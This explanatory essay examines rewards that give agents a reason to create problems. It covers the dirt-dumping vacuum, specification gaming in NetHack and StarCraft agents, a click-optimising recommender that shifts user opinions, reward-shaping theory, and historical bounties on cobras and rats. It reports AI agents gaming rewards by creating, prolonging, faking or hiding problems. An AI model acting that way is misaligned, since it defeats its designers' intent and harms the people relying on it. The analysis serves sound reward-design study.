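# Rewards for solving problems that give agents a reason to create them

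## What it means to create a problem in order to be rewarded for solving it

People and machines are often rewarded for removing problems, such as with a fee for a repair, a bounty for a dead rat, or a point in a training run for each mess cleaned up. If the reward doesn't depend on what caused the problem, and the agent loses little when a problem arises, the agent can gain by causing problems and then solving them. The usual example in artificial intelligence is a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt, and so dumps the dirt out to collect it again.

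Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their AI textbook, imagine an agent that vacuums a dirty floor. A plausible way to judge it is by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. In a footnote they warn that some clever agent will then bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score. In a later edition, the agent instead dumps the dirt it has collected on the floor and cleans it up again, repeatedly during the shift. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) make the same point in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on accidents in machine learning, with an office-cleaning robot that "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward".

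The conclusion of these thought experiments follows from three assumptions: the agent acts to raise its score, the score counts dirt removed, and the agent can produce dirt. Without the last assumption, the agent cannot make a mess in order to clean it up. For example, in the two-square vacuum world that the later edition of the textbook analyses in detail, the agent can only move left, move right or suck, so it could not make a mess under any scoring rule.

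Russell and Norvig explain in the same footnote why someone might choose a measure that is so easy to exploit. The owner wants a clean floor, but weighing the dirt is easier than establishing how clean the floor is. The same problem arises in other work. Repairs, for example, are easier to count than breakdowns that never happened, because repairs produce invoices and time sheets.

### The basic terms

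In this literature, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a program or a mechanic. A reward is whatever the agent gains from a result. For a person it may be money or praise, and for a learning program it is a number the program receives as it acts. A policy is the rule, learned or chosen, that determines what an agent does in each situation. "If the square is dirty, suck; otherwise move to the other square" is a complete policy for the two-square world.

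Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error in which behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. Suppose a vacuum robot is rewarded for sucking up dirt and begins by trying its controls at random. Occasionally it releases dirt from its bag and then sucks it up, which earns a reward. The training algorithm makes both actions more likely, including the release, because on a clean floor there would otherwise have been nothing to suck up. After thousands of repetitions, the robot may learn to dump and collect dirt all day. Whether it does depends on how often it performs this sequence during the random phase and on how well the algorithm credits an early action for a later reward.

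Researchers call the wider phenomenon specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of an objective without doing what its designer wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, uses "reward hacking" as a synonym. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a student who copies the right answers from another student and learns nothing. It also describes a robot arm that was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the red block over. Flipping the block leaves the task undone but makes nothing worse. Dumping dirt in order to clean it up is a more awkward kind of gaming, because it creates more of what the designer wanted removed.

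Economists call a reward a perverse incentive when it gives people reason to act against its purpose, as in the often-told story of a bounty on cobras that led people to breed them. Moral hazard is a narrower idea, from insurance. An owner with fire insurance pays the full cost of precautions while the insurer bears much of the cost of a fire, so the owner takes less care than an uninsured neighbour would. The term was originally a judgement on people. According to *The morals of moral hazard*, insurers attributed the hazard to both the character of the insured and the temptation in the contract, and they had fraud in mind as well as gambling. This section uses the term in its economic sense, which concerns the temptation.

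Moral hazard can weaken the reason to prevent a problem without giving anyone a reason to create one. Insurance that covers part of a loss weakens the owner's reason to prevent a fire, but the owner is still worse off after one. The owner has a reason to start a fire only when the payment exceeds the loss, for instance when the policy pays out more than the house was worth. The vacuum agent has such a reason from the start, because it loses nothing when the floor is dirty and gets a reward for cleaning it.

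### Paying for the repair or for the state of the floor

An agent gets a reward for resolution when it removes a problem, whatever caused it. A reward for condition depends on the state of the environment, such as the absence of problems, and not on the act of repair. Russell and Norvig's example, which rewards an agent for the weight of dirt it cleans up, uses a reward for resolution. The later edition of their chapter recommends a reward for condition instead, with one point for each clean square at each time step.

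Suppose the agent in the two-square world has a fourth action, which dumps a load of dirt from its bag, and starts with both squares clean and one load in the bag. It has 1,000 steps. A reward for resolution gives it one point per load sucked up, and a reward for condition gives it one point per clean square per step. If it does nothing, it earns 0 points under the first rule and 2,000 under the second. If it alternates between dumping and sucking, it sucks up 500 loads and earns 500 points under the first rule. Under the second it earns 1,500, which is 500 fewer than if it had done nothing, because one square is dirty after each dump.

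Small details of the scoring rule can matter as much as its type. *The Vacuum World*, a piece of teaching code from the University of Washington, awards 100 points for each piece of dirt vacuumed up, less one point per step and less 1,000 if the agent fails to return home. The formula counts the pieces of dirt inside the agent's body, so it avoids the textbook's mistake: an agent that emptied itself and refilled would end with the same count and lose points for the extra steps. An agent could still raise its score by fetching new dirt from outside, as in the 1995 footnote, if it had some means of doing so.

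Another patch is to penalise the agent for creating the problem. Course slides from the University of Washington (2022), which still use the dump-and-clean example, raise the possibility of a large penalty for dumping dirt. This would stop the dumping, but the agent could still drive across the floor with muddy wheels or leave the door open on a windy day, unless the designer had thought of those too. Amodei and colleagues make the same objection to penalising a robot for knocking over a vase, because the robot could disrupt its environment in many other ways.

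Rewarding an agent for the state of its environment also gives it a reason to prevent problems, whereas rewarding it for fixing them does not. According to *Reward is not enough* (2022), a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness would need enough social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess. If the robot were instead rewarded for each spill it cleaned up, it would earn more reward when the children were messy. But rewards based on the state of the environment also have loopholes. If the cleaning robot described by Amodei and colleagues is rewarded for not seeing any messes, it might close its eyes or cover the messes with something it cannot see through.

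### Creating, allowing, prolonging and faking

An agent rewarded for solving problems can increase its reward in several ways, which people tend not to distinguish in everyday speech.

Creating a problem means causing a real problem that would not otherwise have occurred. The robot that tips out its bag does this, and so does a firefighter who lights a fire in order to put it out. Allowing a problem means not preventing it, or not ending it for good, when the agent could. A robot allows dust to blow in if it could shut the window but leaves it open. Prolonging a problem means allowing one that is already under way, as when the robot mops the puddle beneath a dripping tap every hour and never reports the tap. Dharna and colleagues record a case from the computer game StarCraft II, in which agents let enemy shields recover so that they could damage the shields again. Faking a problem means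 producing the appearance or evidence of a problem that does not exist, as when the robot logs a spill on a dry floor and claims the points for mopping it.

The differences matter first because the harm arises differently in each case. Creating a problem does new harm. Someone may slip on the dirt before the robot gets back to it, and things are worse for a while even if the repair is perfect. When the agent allows a problem, the harm would have happened without the agent too, but people lose the protection they thought they had. Faking a problem leaves the floor as it was, but the response wastes money on needless work and draws attention away from real spills, and after enough false reports people may stop believing true ones.

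Faking a problem, creating one and allowing one to happen also leave different evidence. An inspector who checks that the fault existed will catch a faked problem but pass a created one, because the fault is real and the repair is good. Catching the creator requires establishing who or what caused the problem. Allowing a problem is harder still to establish, because it requires no act and may leave no trace. The inspector has to argue about what the agent could have done and did not. A strict check on one kind of conduct may therefore do little against the others, and could even push an agent from faking problems towards creating them.

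*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) makes a similar distinction about protection. Tilly calls someone who creates a danger and then charges for protection from it a racketeer, and someone who provides needed protection but has little control over the danger a legitimate protector. He also counts charging for protection from imaginary threats as racketeering, which suits his purpose but doesn't separate faking a problem from creating one. The merchant who pays the local strong man knows who would break the windows and pays out of fear, whereas the owner of the dirt-dumping robot pays because nobody has asked where the dirt came from. Tilly's larger subject is how governments gain power by such means, but this section concerns only the reward for the repair.

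### Three things that look similar

Goodhart's law, in its common wording, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Creating problems for reward is an instance of this, but most instances involve no new problem. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that a robot's cleaning correlates with how much bleach it uses, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain, which wastes the bleach and makes the measure useless but creates no new mess. A robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess doesn't create one either. It does the reverse of faking a problem, because it makes a problem seem absent.

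A robot that honestly tries to clean a stain but smears it because its brush is worn has not prolonged the stain in the sense defined above, since it could do no better. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which describes a set of small test environments for learning agents, distinguishes difficulties that make reward harder to earn, which any agent has an incentive to overcome, from faults in the reward itself, which the agent has no incentive to correct. If the robot loses points for cleaning badly, training will tend to improve its cleaning. If the stain comes back and the robot earns a second reward for removing it again, it no longer has that incentive to improve, and poor work that began as an honest failure may persist because it is rewarded.

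An agent also does not create a problem by profiting from one that arose on its own. A locksmith who charges double at midnight gains from the customer's lost key, but he did not lose it and could not have prevented the loss. People may object to the price, but that objection is not about who caused the problem, and a cap on the locksmith's fee would fully answer it. Tilly is also talking about price when he says that a protector has a stronger claim to legitimacy if he charges no more than his competitors.

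### Trying the definitions on a garage and a software firm

A mechanic who loosens a bolt during a service, then charges two weeks later for tracking down the rattle, has created a problem in order to be paid for solving it. This is true even if the bolt was old and would have worked loose within the year, because the rattle would not otherwise have occurred that week. The customer sees a real fault and a competent repair, and the invoice is accurate.

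Another mechanic skips the inspection that would have shown a worn brake pad, and later earns more by replacing the disc that the pad has ruined. He has allowed the problem, provided that he could have done the inspection. A mechanic with forty cars waiting and no assistant perhaps could not. Even if he could, laziness explains the skipped inspection as well as greed does, and a single case cannot show which was the reason. It would help to know whether garages that earn their money from repairs skip inspections more often than garages that work for a fixed yearly fee. If the mechanic instead inspects the car, finds a leaking hose, and charges to top up the coolant every month without mentioning the hose, he is prolonging the problem.

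A third mechanic fakes a problem by claiming that a working sensor is faulty and billing to replace it. The customer might expose him by asking to see the old part. If he does replace the sensor and damages the wiring in the process, his faking has led him to create a real fault that would not otherwise have occurred. The distinction between faking and creating applies to individual acts, so one person can do both in an afternoon.

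The hardest case is the programmer whose employer pays her a bonus for each bug she fixes, including bugs in her own code. She never plants a bug, but writing tests takes time and earns her nothing, while fixing a bug later earns a bonus. Over a year she stops writing tests, rereads her code less, and believes she has simply become faster. Her code now has bugs that would not have occurred if she had kept her old habits, so by the definition she creates problems, even though she doesn't realize it.

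Every programmer writes bugs, so in the bare causal sense the definition applies to all of them. Her case differs from ordinary error because the reward favours carelessness. On a flat salary, fixing each bug would take up her time later without earning her anything extra, so the afternoon of testing would be worthwhile again. If she stayed just as careless after the change, the bonus was probably not the cause.

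We can tell whether an agent creates problems, and whether a reward explains it, without settling what the agent intended. The phrase "in order to be rewarded" suggests a plan, and Amodei and colleagues write "intentionally", but their argument does not need the word. Dharna and colleagues describe agents trained on the score of the dungeon game NetHack, many of which stayed on the early levels killing monsters and made no progress towards the game's real goal. They write that these agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable" and were maximising the feedback they received. Something similar happened to the programmer, whose bonus reinforced certain habits until they took over. Her employer could get the same result without changing anyone's habits, by promoting whoever fixes the most bugs and letting the careful programmers go. An investigator would find no motive in her e-mails,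 and would learn more by comparing how many bugs her team produces under the bonus and under a salary.

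## When creating a problem pays better than waiting for one

A mechanic paid for each repair might gain by loosening a bolt when the garage is empty, but not when forty cars are waiting. The strength of the incentive to create problems depends on a few quantities, and a two-state model is enough to work out how they combine.

### Waiting and creating

Suppose a machine is either good or has a problem, and time passes in steps. While the machine is good, the agent who looks after it can either wait or create a problem. If the agent waits, a problem arises during that step with probability p. If it creates one, it pays a cost k and the machine certainly has a problem at the next step. Whenever the machine has a problem, the agent spends one step fixing it at a cost of c and collects a fee R, after which the machine is good again. An inspector catches each act of creation with probability q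 and fines the agent F, though the agent keeps the fee. The agent wants to maximize its average income per step over the long run.

An agent that always waits needs 1/p steps on average before a problem arrives, and one more step for the fix. Each cycle therefore takes 1/p + 1 steps and earns R − c, so the average income per step is

p(R − c) / (1 + p).

An agent that always creates completes a cycle in two steps, one to cause the problem and one to fix it. It earns R − c − k per cycle and loses qF to fines on average, so its income per step is

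(R − c − k − qF) / 2.

Suppose the fee R is 10, the cost of a fix c is 2, the cost of creating a problem k is 1, and p is 0.05, so that a problem arrives about once in twenty idle steps. Waiting then earns 0.05 × 8 / 1.05, or about 0.38 a step. Creating problems earns (10 − 2 − 1) / 2 = 3.5 a step if nobody catches the agent, about nine times as much. The machine's owner then has a problem every second step, compared with one every 21 steps when the agent waits.

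Setting the two incomes side by side and rearranging, creating pays better whenever

(R − c)(1 − p) / (1 + p) > k + qF.

With these numbers the left side is 7.24. If the inspector catches one creation in ten, waiting pays better only when the fine exceeds about 62, more than six times the fee. Withholding the fee whenever the inspector traces a problem to the agent is equivalent to a fine of 10, and lowers the creator's income only from 3.5 to 3. That penalty would be enough only if the inspector caught more than 62% of cases.

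Dismissal is a harsher penalty. At q = 0.1, an agent that creates a problem at every opportunity and loses its job when caught lasts ten cycles on average and leaves with 70. An honest agent needs about 184 steps to earn as much. Dismissal therefore deters an agent that expects to keep the job longer than that, but does little to deter a temporary worker.

Agents have more reason to create problems when problems are rarer. If p falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the creator still earns 3.5 a step but the waiting agent earns only 0.08, so creating now earns 44 times as much as waiting. The fine needed to deter creation rises only to about 68, and it never exceeds 70, because an expected fine of 7 cancels everything a cycle of creation earns. Once p passes 7/9, waiting earns more even without a fine, as it does for the mechanic with forty cars outside.

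An agent can create fewer problems than the formula assumes and still earn more than an honest agent. If it creates one problem for each that arrives by itself, it earns 15 in every 23 steps, or 0.65 a step, which is 71% more than the honest agent earns. Problems then occur nearly twice as often as they would with the honest agent. An owner might notice this, but one who doesn't know p has nothing to compare the rate with.

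The fee also discourages prevention. Suppose a filter that costs the agent nothing would halve the rate of problems to 0.025. Installing it would lower the waiting agent's income from 0.38 to 0.20 a step, and a filter that stopped every problem would lower it to zero. An agent that earns only from fixes will therefore not install the filter. Neglecting maintenance until p reaches 0.10 raises its income to 0.73, and leaves no act of creation for an inspector to discover.

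A bad repair can earn the agent even more. If the fix fails after a single quiet step, the agent collects 8 every two steps, or 4 a step. This is more than it earns by creating problems, because it no longer loses k. By the earlier definition, the agent is prolonging a problem if it could have made the repair last.

### Charging for every problem

If the owner charges the agent R whenever a problem begins, whatever caused it, and still pays R for each fix, the charge and the payment cancel. The agent then loses the cost of fixing each problem, plus a further k if it created the problem. In the table, prevention means using the free filter that halves the rate of problems, and an agent that creates a problem is never caught.

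| What the agent does | Fee of 10 per fix: income per step | Same fee, and a charge of 10 per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Waits and fixes | 0.38 | −0.10 |
| Prevents, waits and fixes | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Creates and fixes | 3.50 | −1.50 |

The order has reversed. Creating problems now loses the agent the most money, and preventing them leaves it better off than waiting for them. The owner also needs to know only that a problem has begun, whereas the fine depended on an inspector who could establish who caused it. But even a blameless agent loses about 0.10 a step to bad luck, so nobody would take the job without a base wage.

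With these numbers, any charge above about 6.9 stops the agent from creating problems, so the charge doesn't have to equal the fee. But below 8, the agent still makes a little money on each problem that arises by itself, so it has no reason to prevent any. At a charge of 10, it saves 2 for each problem it prevents, so it will spend up to about 2 to prevent one. An owner who loses 500 every time the machine stops would want the agent to spend far more, and would have to raise the charge and the wage together.

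If the agent can refuse to fix the machine, the scheme gives it a reason to leave the machine broken. After the first problem, an agent that does this is never charged again, because no new problem can begin. Its long-run income is then zero a step, which is better than the −0.10 it would get by fixing problems. Adding a wage for every step doesn't help, since the idle agent collects it too. Paying the wage only for steps in which the machine is good removes the incentive, provided that the wage exceeds pc, here 0.1 a step. This part of the pay is a reward for condition in the sense used earlier.

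### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Reinforcement learning researchers use a similar arrangement, called reward shaping, to help programs learn tasks that are rewarded only at the end. A program may otherwise wander for a long time before it finds anything worth repeating, so designers add intermediate rewards. Some agents, including a simulated cyclist and a football player, learned to collect these rewards without doing the task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which added rewards avoid this problem.

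Their setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each move. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward one step away is worth γ times its face value, and a reward two steps away γ² times. The designer attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

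γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues proved that adding rewards of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses.

If the machine's good state has a potential of 10, its problem state has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9, then a step from good to good adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. Starting a problem adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, and fixing it adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. An agent that creates a problem and then fixes it receives −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9. An agent that does nothing for two steps receives −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9, so even with the 9 points for the fix, the agent gains nothing by creating the problem.

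The two totals agree because the middle terms cancel. Over three steps from s₀ to s₃, the added rewards are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The agent receives the potential of every state in between on arrival and gives it back on departure. As the number of steps grows, the factor in front of the last potential shrinks towards zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This is the same for every policy, because the agent does not choose where it starts. Bahrpeyma (2026) warns in a review of the field, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, that this result is often overstated. Individual moves around a loop can still carry positive rewards, as the fix does here, and the theorem rules out only an overall gain from going round the loop.

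*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of course slides on the 1999 paper, gives a proof that compares the values of actions instead of following the agent's path. The value of an action in a state is the most the agent can expect to earn after taking it. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines these values gives the corresponding equation for the task with the added rewards. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by Φ(s) and leaves their ranking unchanged. It also lowers the value of any fixed policy in that state by Φ(s), so a nearly best policy remains nearly best.

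With γ set to 1, the potentials above give −10 when a problem starts and +10 when it is fixed, which are exactly the charge and the fee of the previous scheme. The fee and the charge cancel, leaving only the costs c and k, and by those costs alone a broken machine is as good as a working one. This is why an agent could do well under that scheme by refusing to fix. By the theorem, shaping preserves the best policy for the designer's original task reward, so it cannot supply a reason to keep the machine running if that reward gives none.

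In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary "in the sense that any other transformation may yield suboptimal policies" unless the designer assumes something more about the task. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on a different subject, restates the theorem more fully in an appendix. If an added reward does not have the potential form, then there is some set of transition probabilities and some task reward for which no best policy of the altered task is a best policy of the original. Such a reward can still be harmless in some tasks. The plain fee of 10 for each fix does not have the potential form, but it gives the agent no reason to create problems if creating one costs more than 7.24, or if the agent has no means of creating one.

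A designer who knows the environment can therefore use a wider range of rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all the rewards that keep the same best policies in a single environment. A new reward does so if each state can be assigned a value such that no action achieves more than that value, and the actions that achieve it are exactly the ones that were best under the old reward. This depends on the transition probabilities, so a reward that keeps the best policies in one environment may change them in another. The paper also shows that two rewards can give the same average reward for every action in one environment and differ by any amount in a second, wherever the effects of actions have changed. By the same reasoning, a fee that was harmless while the robot could only suck up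 dirt needs checking again once the robot can open its bag.

The theorem needs an extra condition if the task stops after a fixed number of steps. The leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T), where T is the last step, then doesn't shrink to zero, so an agent could earn more by finishing in one state than in another. The usual remedy is to give the final state a potential of zero. With that change, if the machine's working day ends after two steps, an agent that creates a problem and fixes it collects −10 in total, the same as an agent that does nothing.

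A designer may also change the potentials while the agent is learning, which could give the agent a reason to break the machine just before the reward for fixing it rises. Bahrpeyma reports a result by Devlin and Kudenko that addresses this. The reward must subtract the potential a state has when the agent leaves it and add the potential the next state has when the agent arrives. Suppose the potential of the good state doubles to 20 during the second step of the earlier example. An agent that breaks the machine and then fixes it receives −10 + 0.9 × 18 = 6.2. An agent that does nothing receives −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, so breaking the machine brings no extra reward.

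The choice of potential affects how fast an agent learns, even though it does not change the best policy, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial estimates already include the potentials. In the example, the shaped agent learns as if it had started with estimates of 10 for a good machine and 0 for a broken one. The potentials act as a hint that experience can correct. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence holds for simple learners that keep a table of values but may not hold for every method that uses neural networks.

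### A test without numbers

Often nobody knows the values of p, k or q. Causal influence diagrams allow a rougher test that requires knowing only which quantities affect which others. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes the method, which is to draw nodes for the agent's decision, its reward and each other relevant quantity, then an arrow wherever one affects another. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that a diagram with a single decision allows for an incentive to control a quantity exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that quantity, to the reward. The paper calls this an instrumental control incentive, because the agent controls the quantity as a means to its reward.

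Choosing a whole policy can count as one decision, so the method fits the two-state model. The arrows run from the agent's policy to the occurrence of problems, then to the number of fixes, and then to income. The test is whether the agent's action affects its reward by changing whether the problem occurs, and here it does. If the agent could not cause or prevent problems, the arrow from its policy to their occurrence would be missing, though the agent might still welcome them, as a locksmith welcomes a lost key.

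*Agent Incentives* applies the test to a program that recommends posts to a user and earns a reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the program may gain by making those opinions more predictable or more emotional. The paper suggests instead rewarding the program for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward.

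The test doesn't show whether an agent has a reason to create problems or to prevent them. When the owner charges the agent for each problem, the agent's action still affects its reward through the occurrence of problems, which is why the charge gives it a reason to prevent them. A flat salary removes this path, and with it both reasons. The diagram doesn't measure the strength of an incentive either, as *Agent Incentives* acknowledges. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that a diagram can establish that an incentive is absent but never that it is present, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. If the path is missing, the designer can stop worrying about that incentive. Otherwise, the designer still has to compare the fees and fines.

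Cutting the path at either end is enough to remove the incentive. The 2019 paper illustrates this with a question-answering system whose predictions might make themselves true, such as a prediction that a company will fail. A coin toss decides whether people read the answer and the system gets no reward, or the system is rewarded for accuracy and nobody reads the answer. The equivalent for repairs would be to pay the mechanic a flat sum for work on cars he has serviced before, and a fee per fix only on cars he has never touched.

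All this depends on the diagram being complete. The same paper notes that a diagram only approximates reality, and mentions that certain sequences of moves in a Super Mario game make it run arbitrary code. Few designers would have drawn an arrow for that. A missing path in a diagram is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the designer knows what the agent can do.

### What the model assumes

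The agent in the model knows every cost and probability. Real agents have to estimate them, and whether a deterrent works depends on those estimates. A fine of 100 deters an agent that puts the chance of detection at 10%, but not one that puts it at 5%. A learning program starts with no estimate. The formulas give the better policy, but an agent may not find it.

The model also has only one agent. Suppose n mechanics share the work and each problem goes to one of them at random. A mechanic who creates a problem still pays the full k but gets the job only one time in n. If the others all wait, creating a problem is profitable with up to seven mechanics but not with eight or more. Competition protects the customer here, unless the mechanics agree to take turns breaking cars. For several learning agents, Bahrpeyma notes that potential-based rewards preserve the equilibria of their interaction,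 which are the combinations of policies where no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. So if taking turns breaking cars was an equilibrium before such rewards were added, it remains one.

Finally, a fix in the model undoes the problem completely, whereas putting out a fire that has killed someone does not return the world to its earlier state. The owner's loss appears in neither income formula, so the agent would choose the same policy whether a breakdown cost the owner 1 or 1,000,000. Giving the damaged state a low potential would not help, because the potentials of intermediate states cancel whatever their size. The designer has to count the damage in the task reward itself.

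## Payments for each problem removed: snakes, rats, thieves and waste gas

A fee for each dead snake or convicted robber can make it profitable to create more of them, but many people will be too honest or too frightened to try. Governments have paid such fees for centuries, so there is some evidence of how people respond. The evidence is uneven, since the most famous case is probably a legend, while court records and factory data support some lesser-known ones.

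### Cobras in British India

The cobra effect takes its name from *Der Kobra-Effekt*, a 2001 book about misguided economic policy by the German economist Horst Siebert. In the usual version of the story, the British rulers of India offered a bounty for dead cobras in Delhi. People bred cobras to collect it, and when the government found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes, leaving Delhi with more cobras than before.

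*How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, a 2025 report by the Indian snake-rescue group Friends of Snakes Society, is the fullest attempt to check the story that people in Delhi bred cobras for a bounty. It draws on newspapers and official papers from 1868 to 1894, which deal mostly with Madras, Bombay and Bengal. The Society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution anywhere in British India. Delhi may well have had a bounty, though, because it then belonged to the province of Punjab, which paid two annas (an eighth of a rupee) per snake in the 1870s.

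The best figures come from Madras, where the government began paying two annas for each venomous snake in 1872. In March of that year it paid for 74 snakes. In March 1873 it paid for 425,057, and over the full year for more than 1.25 million, at a cost of £15,728. In May 1873 it halved the rate and limited the reward to cobras. A London newspaper reported the change that September and mentioned an allegation that some people had bred cobras for the money. The writer doubted it, because Madras had so much snake-filled scrub that the number people could catch seemed unlimited.

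The rise from 74 snakes to 425,057 in a year could have come from breeding or from news spreading about a little-known reward. The count doesn't separate bred snakes from wild ones. The cost alone gave the Madras government a reason to cut the rate, since the newspaper reckoned that the numbers would have trebled if every district had been equally keen.

Officials nevertheless came to believe that people were breeding snakes for the rewards. In 1877 the Bombay government argued against raising its rewards for snakes because this would "put a premium on breeding them", but it cited no case of breeding. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether this was happening, and H. M. Phipson, the society's secretary, called it "highly improbable". As far as he knew, cobras had never bred in confinement, and vipers would have needed a carefully built snake house. He thought the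 rumour came from forest people who collected snakes' eggs, let them hatch, and claimed the reward if the young were venomous.

Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser to the India Office, argued in 1891 that breeding venomous snakes for rewards could never be profitable because they take so long to grow. His support for killing snakes for rewards seems to make him a less reliable witness, since it gave him a strong motive to dismiss objections, though the Society considers him an especially good witness for that reason. His argument is still a good one, and it fits the model's break-even condition. Where wild cobras are plentiful, catching them for an afternoon earns more than feeding captive snakes for months.

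At least one piece of evidence supports the other side. According to *About Snakes and Tigers*, a chapter in an early-1900s travel book on India by the American journalist William Eleroy Curtis, reward payments fell in 1901–02 because officials had discovered people breeding snakes. Curtis got his statistics from the government in Calcutta, and he added that claimants would in future have to show that their snakes had been wild. But he names no place, person or document, and his figures don't fit together easily. He puts the bounty at a dollar a snake and counts 69,668 snakes destroyed, yet gives the total rewards for all animals as only $33,270. That total was less than 8% below the ten-year average of about $36,000, so the fall was small.

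The joke is much older than Siebert's book. Mark Twain, who died in 1910, recalls in his autobiography that his wife once offered a servant a bounty on flies. Any government, he wrote, could have told her that a bounty is the best way to increase wolves in America, rabbits in Australia and snakes in India, because "every patriot goes to raising them". Twain gave no actual example either. Some people in British India may have bred snakes for the reward, but on too small a scale to leave much of a record. Neither Curtis nor any of the older documents mentions breeders releasing their cobras, the step that leaves Delhi worse off in the story.

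### Rat tails in Hanoi

The evidence is better for Hanoi in 1902, when the French colonial authorities feared an outbreak of plague. They had recently built sewers under the French quarter, and brown rats had moved in and begun climbing out of the toilets. The city offered a cent for each dead rat and accepted the tail as proof, because its clerks didn't want to handle thousands of carcasses.

The historian Michael Vann found the case by chance in a French archive in 1995. He told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that the file held about a hundred identical forms, dated April to July 1902, recording the number of rats killed in two districts of the city. The count began at a few hundred a day, was soon often between 7,000 and 14,000, and passed 20,000 on one day. It then fell to a few dozen and finally to zero, and the file contained no explanation for the decline.

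Vann worked out the rest from other records over the next two decades. After about three months, the authorities discovered that people were farming rats, and were also cutting off rats' tails and releasing the animals to breed. They also found a network smuggling rats and other rodents into the city from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam.

Farming rats creates a problem in the sense used here, and so does smuggling them in, at least for Hanoi. Releasing a tailless rat is closer to prolonging a problem, since the rat was already there. It is also deceptive, because the tail was supposed to prove that the rat was dead. Paying for whole carcasses would have stopped this trick but not the farms, whose owners could have killed the rats they bred.

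Published accounts disagree about what the daily counts measure. In Vann's interview, the city's sewer workers refuse to hunt rats, the city offers the bounty, and the large counts come after that. But according to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, hired squads made the largest kills, peaking at 20,114 on 12 June, before the city extended the reward to everyone. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* puts the peak at 20,112 on 21 June and calls the records disorganized and incomplete. If the squads killed those rats, the daily counts don't show whether people farmed them.

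The evidence for rat farming therefore rests on French officials' reports of live rats without tails and farms on the edge of the city. Vietnamese accounts are harder to find, and nobody knows how many farms there were or what share of the tails came from them. The French dropped the bounty and turned to quarantine and to burning sick people's belongings, and often their homes. These measures made the French more hated than the rat hunt had.

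### Thief-takers in London

From 1692, English law paid £40 to those who secured the conviction of a highway robber, more than a London labourer earned in a year. At times a royal proclamation added £100 for robberies in or near London. England had no professional police force, and the rewards attracted thief-takers, private individuals who made a living by catching criminals.

In the summer of 1754 a gang led by Stephen MacDaniel arranged a robbery near Deptford, south-east of London. One member, Thomas Blee, persuaded two young men, Peter Kelly and John Ellis, to help him rob a traveller, James Salmon, who also belonged to the gang. The others stood ready to arrest Kelly and Ellis and give evidence. A jury at Maidstone convicted them, and they now faced hanging. But Joseph Cox, a local high constable, had become suspicious. He arrested Blee, who confessed, and then the rest of the gang.

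Further inquiry showed that in February 1754 the authorities had hanged an innocent man, Joshua Kidden, for robbing Mary Jones, who was working with the gang. The reward depended on a conviction, and a conviction for highway robbery could get the one witness who knew the truth hanged. This made the gang unlikely to be caught, and it carried on until a constable outside its circle looked into a case.

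The courts had trouble deciding what crime MacDaniel and the others had committed. Prosecutors first charged them as accessories to the robbery of Salmon, but the judges held that there had been no robbery because Salmon had agreed to let the pair take his goods. A second court convicted them of conspiracy and sentenced them to prison and the pillory, where a crowd stoned one of them, James Egan, to death. In 1756 a jury found MacDaniel, John Berry and Mary Jones guilty of murdering Kidden, but lawyers doubted whether false testimony could amount to murder, and the three escaped execution.

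The judges' difficulty also affects the classification. Kidden was accused of a robbery that never happened. Kelly and Ellis, however, did set out to rob a stranger and believed they had. The gang had made robbers of two men who might otherwise never have robbed anyone, so this case counts as creating the problem, even though the victim was in on the plan.

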